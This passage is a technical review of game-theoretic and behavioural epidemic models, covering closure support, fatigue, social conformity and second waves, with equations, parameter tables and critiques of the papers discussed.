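C is the share of transmission that closures prevent. People spend an average of 2.5 days in group E (1/σ) and then 5 days infectious (1/γ). With β at 0.54 a day, R0 is 2.7.

If x is the share of people who support closures and L is the accumulated loss, then

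dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(I − εL), and dL/dt = αC − δL

Losses L build up at a rate αC during closures and fade at a rate δ as people and businesses adjust. The parameter ε converts losses into units of prevalence, so support grows when prevalence I exceeds εL and shrinks when it is below εL. The learning rate κ sets how fast opinion spreads.

Schools and workplaces close when at least 50% of people support closure, and reopen when support drops below that. C is therefore C0 during closures and zero otherwise. Pedro and colleagues set C0 to 0.63, or 1 − 1/R0, which is just enough to cut the average number of people infected by a first case from 2.7 to 1. At that value, cases fall during a closure only because some people are already immune.

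### From the first closure to the second wave

In Pedro and colleagues' illustrative simulation, one person in a million is infected at the start and 25% of people support closure. There are no losses yet, so support rises with every infection. Solving the opinion equation for this period shows that support reaches 50% once a share γ(ln 3)/κ of the population has recovered. With κ at 5 a day, that share is 4.4%.

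Closures begin by day 80. Prevalence soon peaks and starts to fall, but support stays high for about two months. One reason is that imitation is slow when almost everybody agrees. Meanwhile, losses raise the prevalence that people need to see before closure seems worthwhile:

| Time | Prevalence at which support holds steady |
|---|---|
| 10 days into the closure | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 0.9% |
| 60 days | 1.8% |
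| 80 days | 2.3% |
| 80 days after reopening | 1.8% |

By day 160, support has dropped below 50% and closures end. Most people are still susceptible, so cases start to rise again. Support keeps falling at first, because prevalence is still low and the losses have not gone away. It recovers too late to prevent a second wave, which peaks around day 240 and is higher than the first.

Pedro and colleagues chose α and ε so that support would begin to drop after two months, because American states were reopening about two months after the national emergency began in March 2020. The timing of the reopening is therefore not a prediction. They estimated κ from Gallup polls taken that March, in which the average share of Americans avoiding crowds, public places and small gatherings rose from 37% to 77% in about a week. Those polls measured people's own precautions, whereas x represents support for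 closing schools and workplaces.

### When second waves occur

Pedro and colleagues simulated two years of the epidemic under many combinations of parameters, usually varying two at a time. Most combinations produced a second wave:

| Parameter | Range | Effect on waves |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious period | 3–7 days | Two waves when varied alone |
| Transmission rate β | 0.42–0.54 a day | Mostly two waves; a third at lower values if the infectious period is long |
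| Effectiveness of closures C0 | 0–0.67 | One large wave if very low; second peak tends to be higher than the first above 0.4 |
| Rate of loss α | 0.003–0.082 a day | Two waves, except at very low values |
| Learning rate κ | 1–500 a day | From one wave to six or seven as it rises |

The learning rate, κ, has the largest effect. When opinion changes very slowly, the disease passes through most of the population before closures can do much, and there is no second wave. When opinion changes quickly, closures begin while almost everybody is still susceptible, so each reopening could start another wave. At a κ of 50, only 0.4% of people would have recovered before the first closure.

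A lower R0 also makes a second wave more likely, which Pedro and colleagues found surprising. A slower epidemic gives the public time to respond, so the first wave ends with little immunity in the population. But more waves do not necessarily mean more infections in total.

The paper reports that the second peak tends to be higher than the first when R0 is below 2.4 and lower when R0 is above 2.4. However, its illustration has a higher second peak at an R0 of 2.7, possibly because it uses a faster learning rate. The paper gives the standard value of κ as 1.5 in one place and 5 in another. With κ at 1.5, 14.6% of people would have recovered before the first closure, leaving fewer to infect in a second wave.

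The rate at which losses fade has a similar problem. Pedro and colleagues describe it as 5% a year, but their standard value of 0.0033 a day removes about 70% of losses in a year. This seems to matter little for the main result, because two waves still occurred across almost all of the range they tested, which extends down to 0.00014 a day, or about 5% a year.

The initial level of support for closures also affects the timing and height of the peaks. Agusto, Erovenko and colleagues (2022), in *To isolate or not to isolate*, put the same opinion and loss equations into a more detailed COVID-19 model with quarantine and hospitals. When 15% of people supported closures at the start, the measures came too late to prevent a high early peak. When 65% did, closures began while there were few cases, and people turned against them before the main outbreak, which was delayed but still severe. Starting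 at 45% gave the lowest peaks, although the second wave was larger than the first.

### Shared losses and personal fatigue

Pedro and colleagues list "behavioral fatigue" among their keywords, but L is not personal fatigue, because it is the same for everybody and depends only on how long closures have lasted. A person who has stayed at home for two months has the same L as one who has broken every rule. Neither can reduce it by taking a break from distancing, whereas a break could reduce personal fatigue.

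Agusto and colleagues write out the payoffs behind the opinion equation. Supporting closure has a payoff of −ρL, where ρ is sensitivity to the losses L, and opposing it has a payoff of −π times the share of people with symptomatic infections, where π is sensitivity to infection. However, one person's opinion changes neither the losses nor the share infected. Supporters and opponents face the same closure, infection risk and losses, so no one gains by free-riding. The payoffs are better understood as reasons for holding an opinion. The variable x measures support for a policy, not compliance, and the model assumes that closures work equally well however many people oppose them.

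A lockdown can also cause personal fatigue. In an example from *Time-varying Cost of Distancing* (2022), people emerge from a strict lockdown so tired of distancing that prevalence reaches 27% in the second wave, close to the 31% expected if nobody distanced voluntarily. This fatigue would be hard to separate from shared losses in national data, because a lockdown makes almost everybody distance for the same length of time. In *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves*, Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal (2020) use case counts to infer how whole countries responded, so the "fatigue" in their title could be personal fatigue or a response to shared losses.

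Following individuals over time would better distinguish the effects of personal fatigue from those of shared losses. Personal fatigue should weaken precautions most among people who have been most careful, while shared losses should reduce support for closures across a whole region, including among people who took few precautions.

### Waves without accumulated losses

Distancing can also rise and fall when its cost never changes. Glaubitz and Fu (2020), in *Oscillatory dynamics in the dilemma of social distancing*, modelled susceptible people who choose between distancing, which protects them completely, and carrying on as normal. The payoffs are

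distancing: −c

not distancing: −CI(1 − exp(−βI))

where c is the cost of distancing for a day, CI is the cost of an infection, and the bracket is the chance of catching the disease that day. If y is the share of susceptible people who distance, and ΔE is the payoff of distancing minus the payoff of not distancing, then

dy/dt = ωy(1 − y) tanh(κΔE/2)

This is imitation with some error. The probability of copying follows a logit rule, and the tanh term is the difference between the probabilities of taking up distancing and of giving it up. κ measures how reliably people pick the better option, and ω sets how often they reconsider.

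The two payoffs are equal at a prevalence of

I* = −(1/β) ln(1 − c/CI)

With β = 0.8, c = 1.8 and CI = 200, I* is 1.1%. Distancing spreads when prevalence is above that level and declines when it is below. Distancing therefore peaks after the wave does, when prevalence has fallen back to 1.1%. So many people are distancing by then that prevalence keeps falling. People gradually give up distancing, and prevalence starts rising again only once enough of them have done so. Distancing is at its lowest when prevalence passes 1.1% again.

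The delay in learning causes these waves. Glaubitz and Fu also worked out that if people adapted perfectly, prevalence would stay at I* without oscillating until enough people were immune to end the epidemic. Reluga's players, who foresee the course of the epidemic, do not produce waves either.

With imperfect adaptation, each wave is smaller than the one before, and the waves stop once the susceptible share drops below γ/β. In the example, with γ at 0.5, there are two waves and 44% of people are eventually infected, compared with about 65% if nobody distanced. Faster learning makes individual waves smaller but can add another, and it often slightly increases total infections. In one set of simulations, the total rose from 43.2% to 44.3% when ω was raised from 5 to 7. Slower learning sometimes leads to fewer infections because people keep distancing after prevalence has fallen, so fewer are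 infectious when the population reaches herd immunity.

In *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, Glaubitz and Fu (2024) model people who choose between masks, distancing and doing nothing, and find that they may switch repeatedly among the three during an epidemic.

Social approval can keep the waves going. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay*, added a reward for doing what most others do to a similar comparison of payoffs, using an SIS model where precautions protect only partially. The waves died out when the reward was small but continued indefinitely when it was larger, and the time between peaks grew with the strength of social influence. Above a higher threshold, everybody stopped taking precautions.

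People may also stop taking precautions because the protection is only partial. Suppose precautions halve exposure. If the risk of infection without them is 75%, they reduce it to 50%, but if it is 99%, they reduce it only to 90%. In the main example of Liu and colleagues, taking precautions is a sixth as bad as being infected, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 17 percentage points, as it does in the first case but not the second. People who abandon precautions during a severe epidemic may therefore have concluded that they will be infected anyway, even if they are not tired of precautions.

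### What accumulated losses add to imitation

Imitation alone could not end a closure in the model of Pedro and colleagues. If ε were zero, support for closures could only rise, because nothing would reduce it, and there would be a single wave. Their simulations show much the same when losses build up very slowly. Some cost is therefore necessary for a second wave, but Glaubitz and Fu show that a constant cost can be enough, so a second wave is not evidence that losses accumulate.

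With a constant cost, a prevalence of 1% always pushes behaviour in the same direction, but when losses accumulate, its effect changes over time. In the illustrative simulation, it increases support for closures during about the first 32 days of closure and reduces it after that. If closures continued indefinitely, prevalence would eventually have to exceed 10% to sustain support.

Because losses accumulate, the public also accepts the first closure more quickly than later ones. If the loss from closures were constant and equivalent to a prevalence of 1%, support in the simulation would fall from 25% to about 3% in the first 50 days, while cases were still rare. When losses accumulate instead, people start with none to weigh against the first cases, so support rises from the start. By a second closure, they are still weighing the losses from the first, which take about seven months to halve.

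Those lasting losses also keep schools and workplaces open for a while. If the losses disappeared on reopening, any remaining infection would immediately push support back above 50%, and closures would resume before a second wave could develop.

Carrignon, Bentley and colleagues (2022), in *How social learning shapes the efficacy of preventative health behaviors*, argue instead that the sudden switch between closing and reopening at 50% support sets off the second wave in Pedro and colleagues' model. They argue that their own model of individual choices would not produce a second wave without further changes. A sudden switch is not essential, since Glaubitz and Fu's model produces waves without one. But it probably makes a second wave larger, because reopening removes protection from everybody on the same day, whereas people in Glaubitz and Fu's model give up distancing gradually.

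This makes it hard to say why the second peak is often higher than the first in one model and lower in the other. Lasting losses delay the second closure, but the sudden reopening may matter as much. Pedro and colleagues did not test versions of their model with a constant cost or a gradual reopening, which would show how much each factor contributes.

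## A network model that combines fatigue, risk perception and social influence

The closure model of Pedro and colleagues gives everybody the same accumulated loss. Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Game-theoretic modeling of collective decision-making during epidemics*, keep a separate record of effort for each person. People in the model tire of their own precautions, fear infection and like to do what their neighbours do, so one person's fatigue can affect other people's compliance.

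### Separate networks for influence and infection

The model places people in two networks. One, the influence layer, links each person to those whose behaviour influences them, and its links never change. In the simulations, people have eight neighbours in this layer on average. Most links join people who are close together on a ring, but about one in eight leads to someone picked at random.

The contact layer consists of the physical meetings through which the disease spreads. At every step, each person becomes active with their own fixed probability, and active people meet a set number of others from anywhere in the population. These meetings end before the next step. Most people are rarely active, while a few are active much of the time. People conform to a stable circle but can catch the disease from almost anyone, so careful friends give them little direct protection.

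A susceptible person who meets N infectious people becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the risk per meeting. Protective behaviour multiplies this probability by 1 − σ, where σ is its effectiveness. In the influenza simulations, p is 0.066 and σ is 0.95, so meeting three infectious people carries a risk of 18.5% without protection and 0.9% with it. Protection reduces only the risk of becoming infected, so an infected person who takes precautions is as likely to infect others as one who doesn't.

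### What each person weighs

At every step, each person compares the payoffs of the two actions:

not protecting: (1 − x) − u

protecting: x + r(I) − f

Here x is the share of the person's neighbours who protect, u is the strength of government restrictions, r(I) is the perceived risk at prevalence I, and f is the person's own frustration, which includes fatigue. The advantage of protecting is the difference:

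ΔE = (2x − 1) + u + r(I) − f

The first term is social influence, which has the same form as the group-pressure term used by Oraby and colleagues. It ranges from −1, when no neighbours protect themselves, to +1, when all of them do.

Restrictions make going unprotected less attractive. They reduce transmission only by changing people's choices, whereas the closures in Pedro and colleagues' model reduce it directly. A value of u above 1 is severe because it outweighs the influence of neighbours even when all of them are unprotected.

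Perceived risk is r(I) = kIᵃ, where I is prevalence and k is 3 throughout. A lower exponent a represents a more cautious population. At a prevalence of 1%, r is 0.3 in a cautious population (a = ½), 0.03 in one that reacts in proportion (a = 1) and 0.0003 in one that is slow to react (a = 2).

Frustration is a sum over the person's own past:

f = c + c × (γ × yesterday + γ² × the day before + γ³ × the day before that + …)

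Each past day counts as 1 if the person protected and 0 if not. Protecting today has an immediate cost c. The accumulation factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much people still feel the burden of past protection. (In earlier equations, γ was the recovery rate and β the transmission rate. Here β measures rationality.) If γ is 0, only today's cost matters and there is no fatigue. If γ is 0.9, the accumulated cost halves after about six and a half days without protecting.

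People then choose according to a logit rule, where β is their sensitivity to payoffs. Ye and colleagues set β to 6 in all simulations. They also assume that everyone is myopic, which they consider reasonable because the course of a long epidemic is uncertain.

### How fatigue overcomes conformity

Suppose there are no infections and no restrictions, and all of a person's neighbours protect. Then ΔE is 1 − f. With c = 0.12 and γ = 0.9, a person who protects every day becomes steadily less likely to continue:

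| Days already spent protecting | Frustration f | Chance of protecting today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 74% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.15 | 28% |
| No limit | 1.20 | 23% |

Frustration levels off at c/(1 − γ), or 1.2. After about 16 days it equals the influence of unanimous neighbours, and from then on the person would rather stop protecting. Multiplying the daily probabilities gives only a 3% chance of protecting for that long without a break.

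Even a person whose frustration has reached its maximum needs only two days without protecting to bring it just below 1. Protecting is then the better choice again, provided that the neighbours have kept protecting themselves.

Neighbours may also stop protecting themselves, which is how fatigue spreads. If one of eight neighbours stops, the social term falls from 1 to 0.75, and frustration outweighs it after nine days instead of 16. If half of them stop, the social term is zero and even a rested person would prefer not to protect themselves. Full compliance therefore breaks down once the neighbours get tired too. For a well-mixed population with average fatigue, the formulas imply that compliance can settle only at about 0.1% when there are no infections or restrictions.

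The main text gives c as 0.1, while the appendix gives 0.12. At 0.1, frustration levels off at 1.0 and the person in the example would go on protecting themselves half of the time, not 23%. The appendix value is probably the intended one, because Ye and colleagues explain there that people are sure to give up protection after an epidemic if γ is greater than 1 − c. That condition is met when c is 0.12 but not when it is 0.1.

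### When an outbreak can start

Ye and colleagues derived the condition under which a new outbreak dies out quickly. If μ is the probability of recovering at each step and m is the number of people an active person meets, the condition is

p/μ < 1/(m(A + B)(1 − σx₀))

A is the average activity in the population and B is the square root of the average squared activity, which is larger when a few people are much more active than the rest. x₀ is the share of people who protect when there is hardly any disease. It is approximately

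x₀ = exp(−βc)/(exp(β(1 − u)) + (1 − β)exp(−βc))

The derivation assumes constant restrictions, no accumulated fatigue and a large population in which everybody influences everybody else. Assuming no fatigue is reasonable at the start of an outbreak, when nobody has been careful for long. The formula for x₀ also requires that nobody protects themselves at first, that people are fairly rational and that restrictions are weak. It gives a negative share at u = 1.2 and c = 0.12, so it cannot be used for a severe lockdown.

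Within those limits, behaviour barely affects whether an outbreak can start. With β = 6, c = 0.3 and no restrictions, x₀ is 0.04%. Restrictions of 0.5 raise x₀ to 0.9%, which makes it less than 1% harder for the disease to invade. The effect is this small because people conform, so almost nobody wants to be the first to take precautions. Behaviour matters only once the disease has spread far enough to frighten people.

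### Eradication, repeated waves or endemic infection

The first simulations use an SIS disease modelled on gonorrhoea, with an R0 of 1.6 and an average infection of 55 days. Each step is a week, and 20 of the 20,000 people are infected at the start. Protection (such as condoms) is 99% effective. Ye and colleagues assumed that this kind of protection does not become more tiring with use, so they set c to 0.3 and γ to zero, which switches off the fatigue term. There are also no restrictions, and only perceived risk varies.

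In the cautious population, people adopted protection quickly and kept it up, and the disease disappeared. The proportional population went through repeated waves of infection and protection. In the slow population, only some people responded and the infection became endemic.

Ye and colleagues define a critical prevalence above which fear alone makes protecting the better choice, even if no neighbour does it. This requires r(I) to exceed 1 + c, or 1.3. For the cautious population they put the critical prevalence at about 18%, but in the simulation people adopted protection en masse at about 6%. The few people who protect early under logit choice make protection more attractive to their neighbours.

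The model's equation for a well-mixed population gives the same figure. Below a prevalence of 6.0%, compliance can stay close to zero. Above it, that low level no longer exists and compliance has to jump. The next table gives both thresholds for each population. Its last column shows the prevalence at which a well-mixed version settles if people ignore each other:

| Risk perception | Fear alone is enough at | Early adopters tip everybody at | Simulated outcome | Prevalence without social influence |
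|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18.8% | 6.0% | Eradication | 0.5% |
| Proportional | 43.3% | 24.5% | Repeated waves | 6% |
| Slow | 65.8% | 49.5% | Endemic infection | 19% |

If nobody protected themselves, an SIS disease with an R0 of 1.6 would settle at a prevalence of 37.5%. That is high enough to reach the tipping point in the cautious and proportional populations but not in the slow one, which is why only the slow population never responds as a whole.

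The tipping point does not explain why the cautious population eliminated the disease and the proportional one did not. In a well-mixed population with no fatigue, once almost everyone took protection, it would stay at 98% even after the last infection. In a network, people who lapse can form clusters. Someone at the edge of a cluster has some neighbours who protect themselves and some who have lapsed, so conformity roughly cancels out and the choice depends on whether r(I) exceeds c. In the cautious population, r(I) exceeds c down to a prevalence of 1%, but in the proportional one only down to 10%. The proportional population therefore probably starts to relax while the disease is still common, whereas the cautious one waits until it has almost gone.

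Fatigue might have prevented the cautious population from eradicating the disease. Eradication took a long period of continuous protection, and infections last about eight weeks on average. With γ at 0.9 and c at 0.12, even a person whose neighbours were all protecting themselves would want to stop after 16 steps, unless enough infection remained to worry them. The simulations do not show whether the disease would still have disappeared.

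### What happens without social influence

Ye and colleagues repeated the gonorrhoea runs without the social term, so that ΔE was r(I) − c. The disease then became endemic in all three populations, without lasting waves, and part of each population protected itself.

Social influence therefore helped the cautious population, because it led almost everyone to protect themselves instead of only some people. It hurt the slow population, where people conformed to not protecting themselves and prevalence peaked higher than without social influence. According to the formulas, 14% of people protect themselves at any time when there are no infections if they ignore their neighbours, compared with 0.04% if they conform. When R0 is only 1.6, not much more than 14% of people need to protect themselves to keep the disease rare.

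Conformity helps if the population moves towards protecting itself, which depends on how the fear of infection and any restrictions compare with the burden of protection. Social pressure could therefore hinder a government at the beginning of an epidemic and help it a month later.

### The influenza of 1918

The second set of simulations adds fatigue and uses an SIR disease modelled on the 1918 influenza. R0 is 2, infections last 4.1 days on average and each time step is one day. Ye and colleagues gave this population the slow risk perception because governments suppressed news of the disease during the war. Restrictions of u = 0.5 begin when 1% of the population is infected and last 28 days, in line with historical lockdowns.

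The simulated epidemic had three waves with a very large second one, as the real epidemic did. The match is only qualitative, because Ye and colleagues did not measure how closely the simulated waves fit recorded deaths. They took the disease parameters from earlier studies but did not estimate the behavioural ones from data. They chose c and γ so that fatigue would eventually be about as strong as the other terms. They also do not report a 1918 run with γ set to zero, which would have shown whether the waves depended on fatigue.

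Fear contributed very little to protection in these runs. A plain SIR epidemic with an R0 of 2 peaks at a prevalence of about 15%, where r is 0.07, less than the immediate cost of protecting for a day. Protection depended mainly on restrictions and conformity, so the waves are better evidence of what happens when governments impose and lift restrictions than of how people respond to danger.

Mild restrictions failed even when they lasted forever. With u fixed at 0.4 from the start, the outbreak reached more than 60% of the population. The reason is again that nobody wants to go first. The table shows how likely a rested person is to protect if none of their neighbours do and there is hardly any disease (with c at 0.12):

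| Restrictions u | Chance of protecting |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 7.4% |
| 1.2 | 62% |

In a well-mixed version of the model, these first adopters set off general adoption if u is above about 0.55. The constant policy of 0.4 is well below this threshold, and the historical value of 0.5 is slightly below it. A small difference in severity can therefore produce a large difference in compliance.

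### Gradual and abrupt lifting of restrictions

Ye and colleagues then compared two lockdowns that were both severe enough to make most people protect. Each began when 1% of people were infected and stayed at full strength for 21 days:

| | Long phase-out | Short phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength u | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Time taken to reduce u to zero | 42 days | 7 days |
| Total effort (sum of daily u) | 29.4 | 29.4 |
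| Result | Disease eradicated | Further waves |

(The appendix gives the short phase-out as eight steps, which may be the same schedule if the eighth step is the first day without restrictions.)

They concluded that once restrictions are severe enough to produce collective protection, eradication depends mainly on lifting them slowly. They reasoned that a gradual end avoids repeated waves and further lockdowns, which would cause more deaths and cost more money.

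However, the milder lockdown also lasted longer than the severe one, 63 days against 28, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of lifting restrictions gradually. Restrictions of 0.7 that lasted 42 days and then ended abruptly would have had the same total effort of 29.4. Simulating that schedule would show whether the slow phase-out mattered or just the extra time.

The value of c also matters more here than in the rest of the paper. In a well-mixed population that is already worn out, near-universal protection collapses once u falls below about 0.61 if c is 0.12, or 0.45 if c is 0.1. When c is 0.12, u reaches that threshold five days into the long phase-out and a little over three days into the short one, so the gradual policy delays the collapse by less than two days. When c is 0.1, the delay is more than ten days. People do not all stop on the day u crosses the threshold, and some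 clusters in the network may keep protecting themselves for longer, but the benefit of a slow exit seems to depend on how tiring protection is.

A few days can be decisive in a population of 20,000, where 1% is only 200 people. After three weeks of near-universal protection, perhaps a handful of them are still infected, and whether the disease dies out then depends largely on chance. Eradication is also permanent in the simulation because nobody reintroduces the disease. In a real country, most people would still be susceptible, and a single imported case could start another outbreak.

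### Proofs for a simpler version

Apart from the threshold for a new outbreak, the results so far come from simulation. Frieswijk, Zino and colleagues (2022), in *A mean-field analysis of a network behavioural-epidemic model*, simplified the model enough to prove what happens in the long run. They dropped fatigue and restrictions, replaced logit choice with imitation and made protection perfectly effective. They also assumed that everybody influences everybody else and is equally active. If time is measured in average infectious periods, the model becomes

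dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1 + ζI − c)

dI/dt = R0(1 − x)I(1 − I) − I

where x is the share of the population who protect and ζ is the strength of risk perception. The behavioural equation has the same form as the norm model of Oraby and colleagues. The difference is that Frieswijk and colleagues require c to be greater than 1, so that the cost of protecting outweighs even unanimous social approval when there is no disease. Full compliance can then never sustain itself, as it could in Oraby and colleagues' model and in the gonorrhoea runs, where c was 0.3.

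If R0 is greater than 1, the outcome depends on ζ. The paper works through an example in which R0 and c are both 3, and its formulas give these results:

| Risk perception ζ | Share protecting | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 67% |
| 8 | 46% | 39% |
| 9.5 | Rises and falls forever | Rises and falls forever |

The outcome changes at ζ = 6, where protection first becomes worthwhile, and at ζ = 9, where the steady state becomes unstable. For the range of parameters that includes the last row, Frieswijk and colleagues proved that the population always ends up in a repeating cycle unless it starts with no disease, or with everybody or nobody protecting. As fear of infection increases, prevalence first falls and then no longer settles at a constant level. The disease is never eradicated, unlike in the cautious population of Ye and colleagues, partly because c is higher and partly because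 the equations describe an infinite population, which has no last case to recover.

The equations also confirm that lasting waves need social influence in this kind of model. If compliance rises slightly above its steady level, the term 2x makes protecting more attractive and pushes compliance up further, which counteracts the stabilising effect of falling prevalence. Without the social terms, nothing amplifies the disturbance and the waves always die out near the steady state. This agrees with the gonorrhoea runs, in which the waves disappeared when social influence was removed.

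In Liu and colleagues' model, lasting waves also depend on social influence. Stronger influence makes the waves longer because each cycle passes closer to the state in which nobody complies. Behaviour changes very slowly near that state, so infection stays near its peak for longer.

They also found that exaggerating the danger can backfire. This cannot happen in the model of Ye and colleagues, because r never falls as prevalence rises. In an example where R0 is 2.3 and precautions halve exposure, their formula implies that precautions spread from a few people only if the population believes the disease is between about 0.4 and 2.4 times as infectious as it really is. Above that range, precautions don't spread because people expect to be infected whatever they do.

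*Opinion-driven risk perception and reaction in SIS epidemics* (2024) models peer pressure as acting on opinions instead of payoffs. When the disease is infectious enough, the same population can settle at a higher or lower prevalence than in the plain SIS model, depending on whether people initially tend to take risks or avoid them. Strong peer pressure can eliminate the infection if people start out cautious and feel enough urgency.

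### How much difference logit choice makes

Frieswijk and colleagues changed the revision rule as well as the payoffs, so their proofs may not apply to people who follow logit choice. Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026) compared the two rules in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* and found that less rational people can bring about better or steadier outcomes.

One of their results concerns diseases with an R0 between 1 and 2. Under imitation, protection disappears when there is no disease, so the infection can always invade. Logit choice prevents this if β is low enough, because at β = 0 half of the population protects at any moment, which is enough to stop such a disease. With an R0 of 1.6, 37.5% have to protect. If going unprotected is better by 1 unit when there is no disease, at least that many people protect by mistake as long as β is below 0.51. This threshold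 is far below the value of 6 that Ye and colleagues used, and stopping the infection this way requires more than a third of the population to keep taking precautions when there is no disease.

The proof also assumes that people are at least as tempted to go unprotected when others protect themselves as when others do not. This assumption fits free-riding, but conformity has the opposite effect, so the result does not automatically extend to the payoffs of Ye and colleagues.

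Another result does cover conformity. When R0 is above 2 and half of the population protects at the steady state, that state can be stable for low β and unstable for high β, because highly rational people overreact to small changes in payoffs. For the example of Frieswijk and colleagues at ζ = 9, the formula of Maitra and colleagues predicts that stability is lost at β = 3. Noisy choices (low β) can therefore prevent lasting waves that social influence would otherwise cause. Maitra and colleagues also simulate a case in which infection keeps oscillating under imitation but settles under logit choice with a low β.

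Collins, Xu and Brown (2022), in *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments*, asked when everybody will end up protecting themselves. They combined an SIS epidemic with a network of people who prefer to match their neighbours and who revise their choices one at a time, following a version of logit choice. Payoffs in this game depend on the whole history of the epidemic, which makes it hard to analyse, so they compared it with a simpler game in which payoffs are fixed and protection is never more attractive than in the original. If nearly rational people almost always protect themselves in the simpler game, they will in the original game too.

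Fatigue would make this comparison much less useful. To guarantee that protecting is never more attractive in the simpler game, we would have to set the fixed payoffs as if everybody were permanently exhausted. In the influenza runs, that means subtracting 1.2 a day from the payoff for protecting, even for people who have never taken a precaution.

Fatigue is also missing from the other proofs, and Frieswijk and colleagues list it as a task for future work. Adding it would require at least one more equation to track how tired people are. Their proof that cycles occur uses a theorem that applies only to systems of two equations, so they would need a different method.

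*Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (Alsammani and Mohammed, 2026) analyses fatigue without game theory. People in the model enter a protective state and leave it after a limited time, without comparing payoffs. Their behaviour does not change the conditions for a new outbreak, much as behaviour barely affected them in the model of Ye and colleagues. It does lower the long-run level of infection and can produce self-sustaining cycles. Fatigue limits how much of the potential protection people achieve, so the effect of a precaution depends on how long they keep it up as well as on how well it works.

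## Whether fatigue alone can cause a second wave

The 1918 runs of the network model combined fatigue with restrictions and conformity, so they cannot show what fatigue does by itself. The economists Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos studied fatigue alone in the 2023 version of *Time-varying Cost of Distancing*, and proved that when people tire of distancing during an SIR epidemic, the peak is higher and later but there is no second peak. Other researchers attribute the large second waves of COVID-19 to fatigue. The two groups use "fatigue" to mean different things, and their models also differ in how quickly people react to infection.

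### Choosing how much to distance

Each susceptible person in the model chooses an exposure ε between 0 (complete isolation) and 1 (normal life). Distancing is 1 − ε. The daily risk of infection is βεI, where β is once more the transmission rate and γ will again be the recovery rate. Leaving out a constant, the person's daily payoff is

−(c/2)(1 − ε)² − βηIε

where c is the cost of distancing and η is the cost of an infection. The squared term makes the first small precautions cheap and complete isolation expensive. The best response is

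1 − ε = βηI/c

up to a maximum of 1. Distancing doubles when prevalence doubles, and halves when its cost doubles.

A two-action game can produce the same behaviour. Suppose everybody either isolates completely or carries on as normal, and the cost of isolating is spread evenly across the population from 0 to c. People isolate if their cost is below βηI, so a share βηI/c of the population isolates. The average level of distancing therefore corresponds to the share of people who comply. The match is looser with fatigue, because only the people who isolate would get tired.

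For the start of COVID-19, Carnehl and colleagues use an R0 of 3.1, a seven-day infection, a base cost of 2 and an infection cost of about 2,762. Complete isolation then has a cost of 1 a day, so catching the disease is as bad as seven and a half years of complete isolation. With these values, people cut their exposure by 31% when prevalence is 0.05% and by 61% when it is 0.1%.

Fatigue makes the cost depend on the person's own past:

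c(t) = c0 + k ∫ exp(−r(t − τ))(1 − ε(τ)) dτ

The integral runs from the start of the epidemic to the present. The accumulation rate k is how fast distancing adds to fatigue, and the recovery rate r is how fast fatigue wears off. In terms of daily change,

dc/dt = k(1 − ε) − r(c − c0)

This is a continuous version of the frustration term in the network model. Fatigue cannot exceed k/r, even for someone who isolates completely forever. In the main example, k is 0.02 and r is 0.05, so fatigue adds at most 0.4 to the base cost of 2, and half of it fades after two weeks of normal life. When prevalence levels off, people in the example distance by about 68%, so their fatigue is about 0.27.

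### Why there is only one peak

Prevalence changes at a rate I(βεS − γ), so at any peak or trough, exposure must equal γ/(βS). Two forces decide which of the two it is. Infections use up susceptible people, which slows transmission, while a rising cost makes people distance less, which speeds it up. At a trough, the second force has to be at least as strong as the first, which requires

(dc/dt)/c² ≥ ε²/η

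Suppose prevalence peaks and later reaches a trough. Fewer people are susceptible by then, so holding infections steady takes less distancing than it did at the peak. If the cost is at least as high as at the peak, fatigue must be growing more slowly, because less distancing is adding to it and at least as much is wearing off. Fatigue was already growing too slowly at the peak to push prevalence up, and it would now have to grow even faster to do so because exposure is higher.

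The other possibility is that the cost is lower at the trough than at the peak. While prevalence is falling, the cost can turn from rising to falling but not from falling to rising, so it must be falling or level at the trough. A cost that is not rising gives people no reason to distance less. The trough is therefore impossible in both cases, and a second wave cannot occur without one.

The proof works for any k and r, even if people never recover from fatigue (r = 0), but it requires prevalence to be rising at the start. If prevalence is falling at first, a rising cost can make it increase later.

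Carnehl and colleagues say that the cost must rise extremely fast for a second wave to occur. In their example, though, a cost of 2 would have to rise by only about 0.00015 a day, or less than 3% in a year, to satisfy the condition. The timing is more demanding, because the cost must grow slowly enough for prevalence to peak and then grow faster, relative to its own square, at the trough. A cost that rises at a constant speed forever produces only one peak. By the same condition, so does one that grows exponentially from the start, because (dc/dt)/c² shrinks as c grows.

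A sudden increase in cost can cause a second wave, although steady growth cannot. In one of their simulations without fatigue, a holiday season raises the cost from 2 to 2.2 on day 80. Prevalence then rises again and peaks around day 100, roughly 10% above the first peak.

### A higher and later peak

Prevalence always peaks higher with fatigue than without it, and never earlier. In the main example, the peak comes on day 96 with fatigue instead of day 36. The peak calculated from the formulas is about 0.125% of the population with fatigue, compared with 0.11% without it.

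Distancing at the peak is almost the same in both cases, at about two-thirds, because it depends only on how many people are still susceptible. Tired people distance that much only when infection is more prevalent. Fatigue in this model therefore mainly raises prevalence, and a survey that measured only compliance at the peak would miss this effect.

Tired people distance most on day 62, then relax for five weeks while prevalence is still rising. If the cost of distancing were constant, distancing would rise and fall exactly with prevalence, so a decline in distancing before the peak points to fatigue.

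The single peak is also hard to recognise as a wave, because prevalence stays almost constant after it. These very cautious people distance just enough to stop prevalence growing. At that rate, and without fatigue, it would take about 11 years for half the population to have been infected. Vaccines, new variants or waning immunity would change the course of any real epidemic long before then. The theorem isolates the effect of fatigue, but it is a poor guide to how many waves to expect over several years.

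### When a government can lift restrictions

Restrictions enter the model as a lower cost of distancing. When restaurants are closed, people give up less by staying at home. For any state of the epidemic there is a threshold distancing cost

threshold = β²ηSI/(βS − γ)

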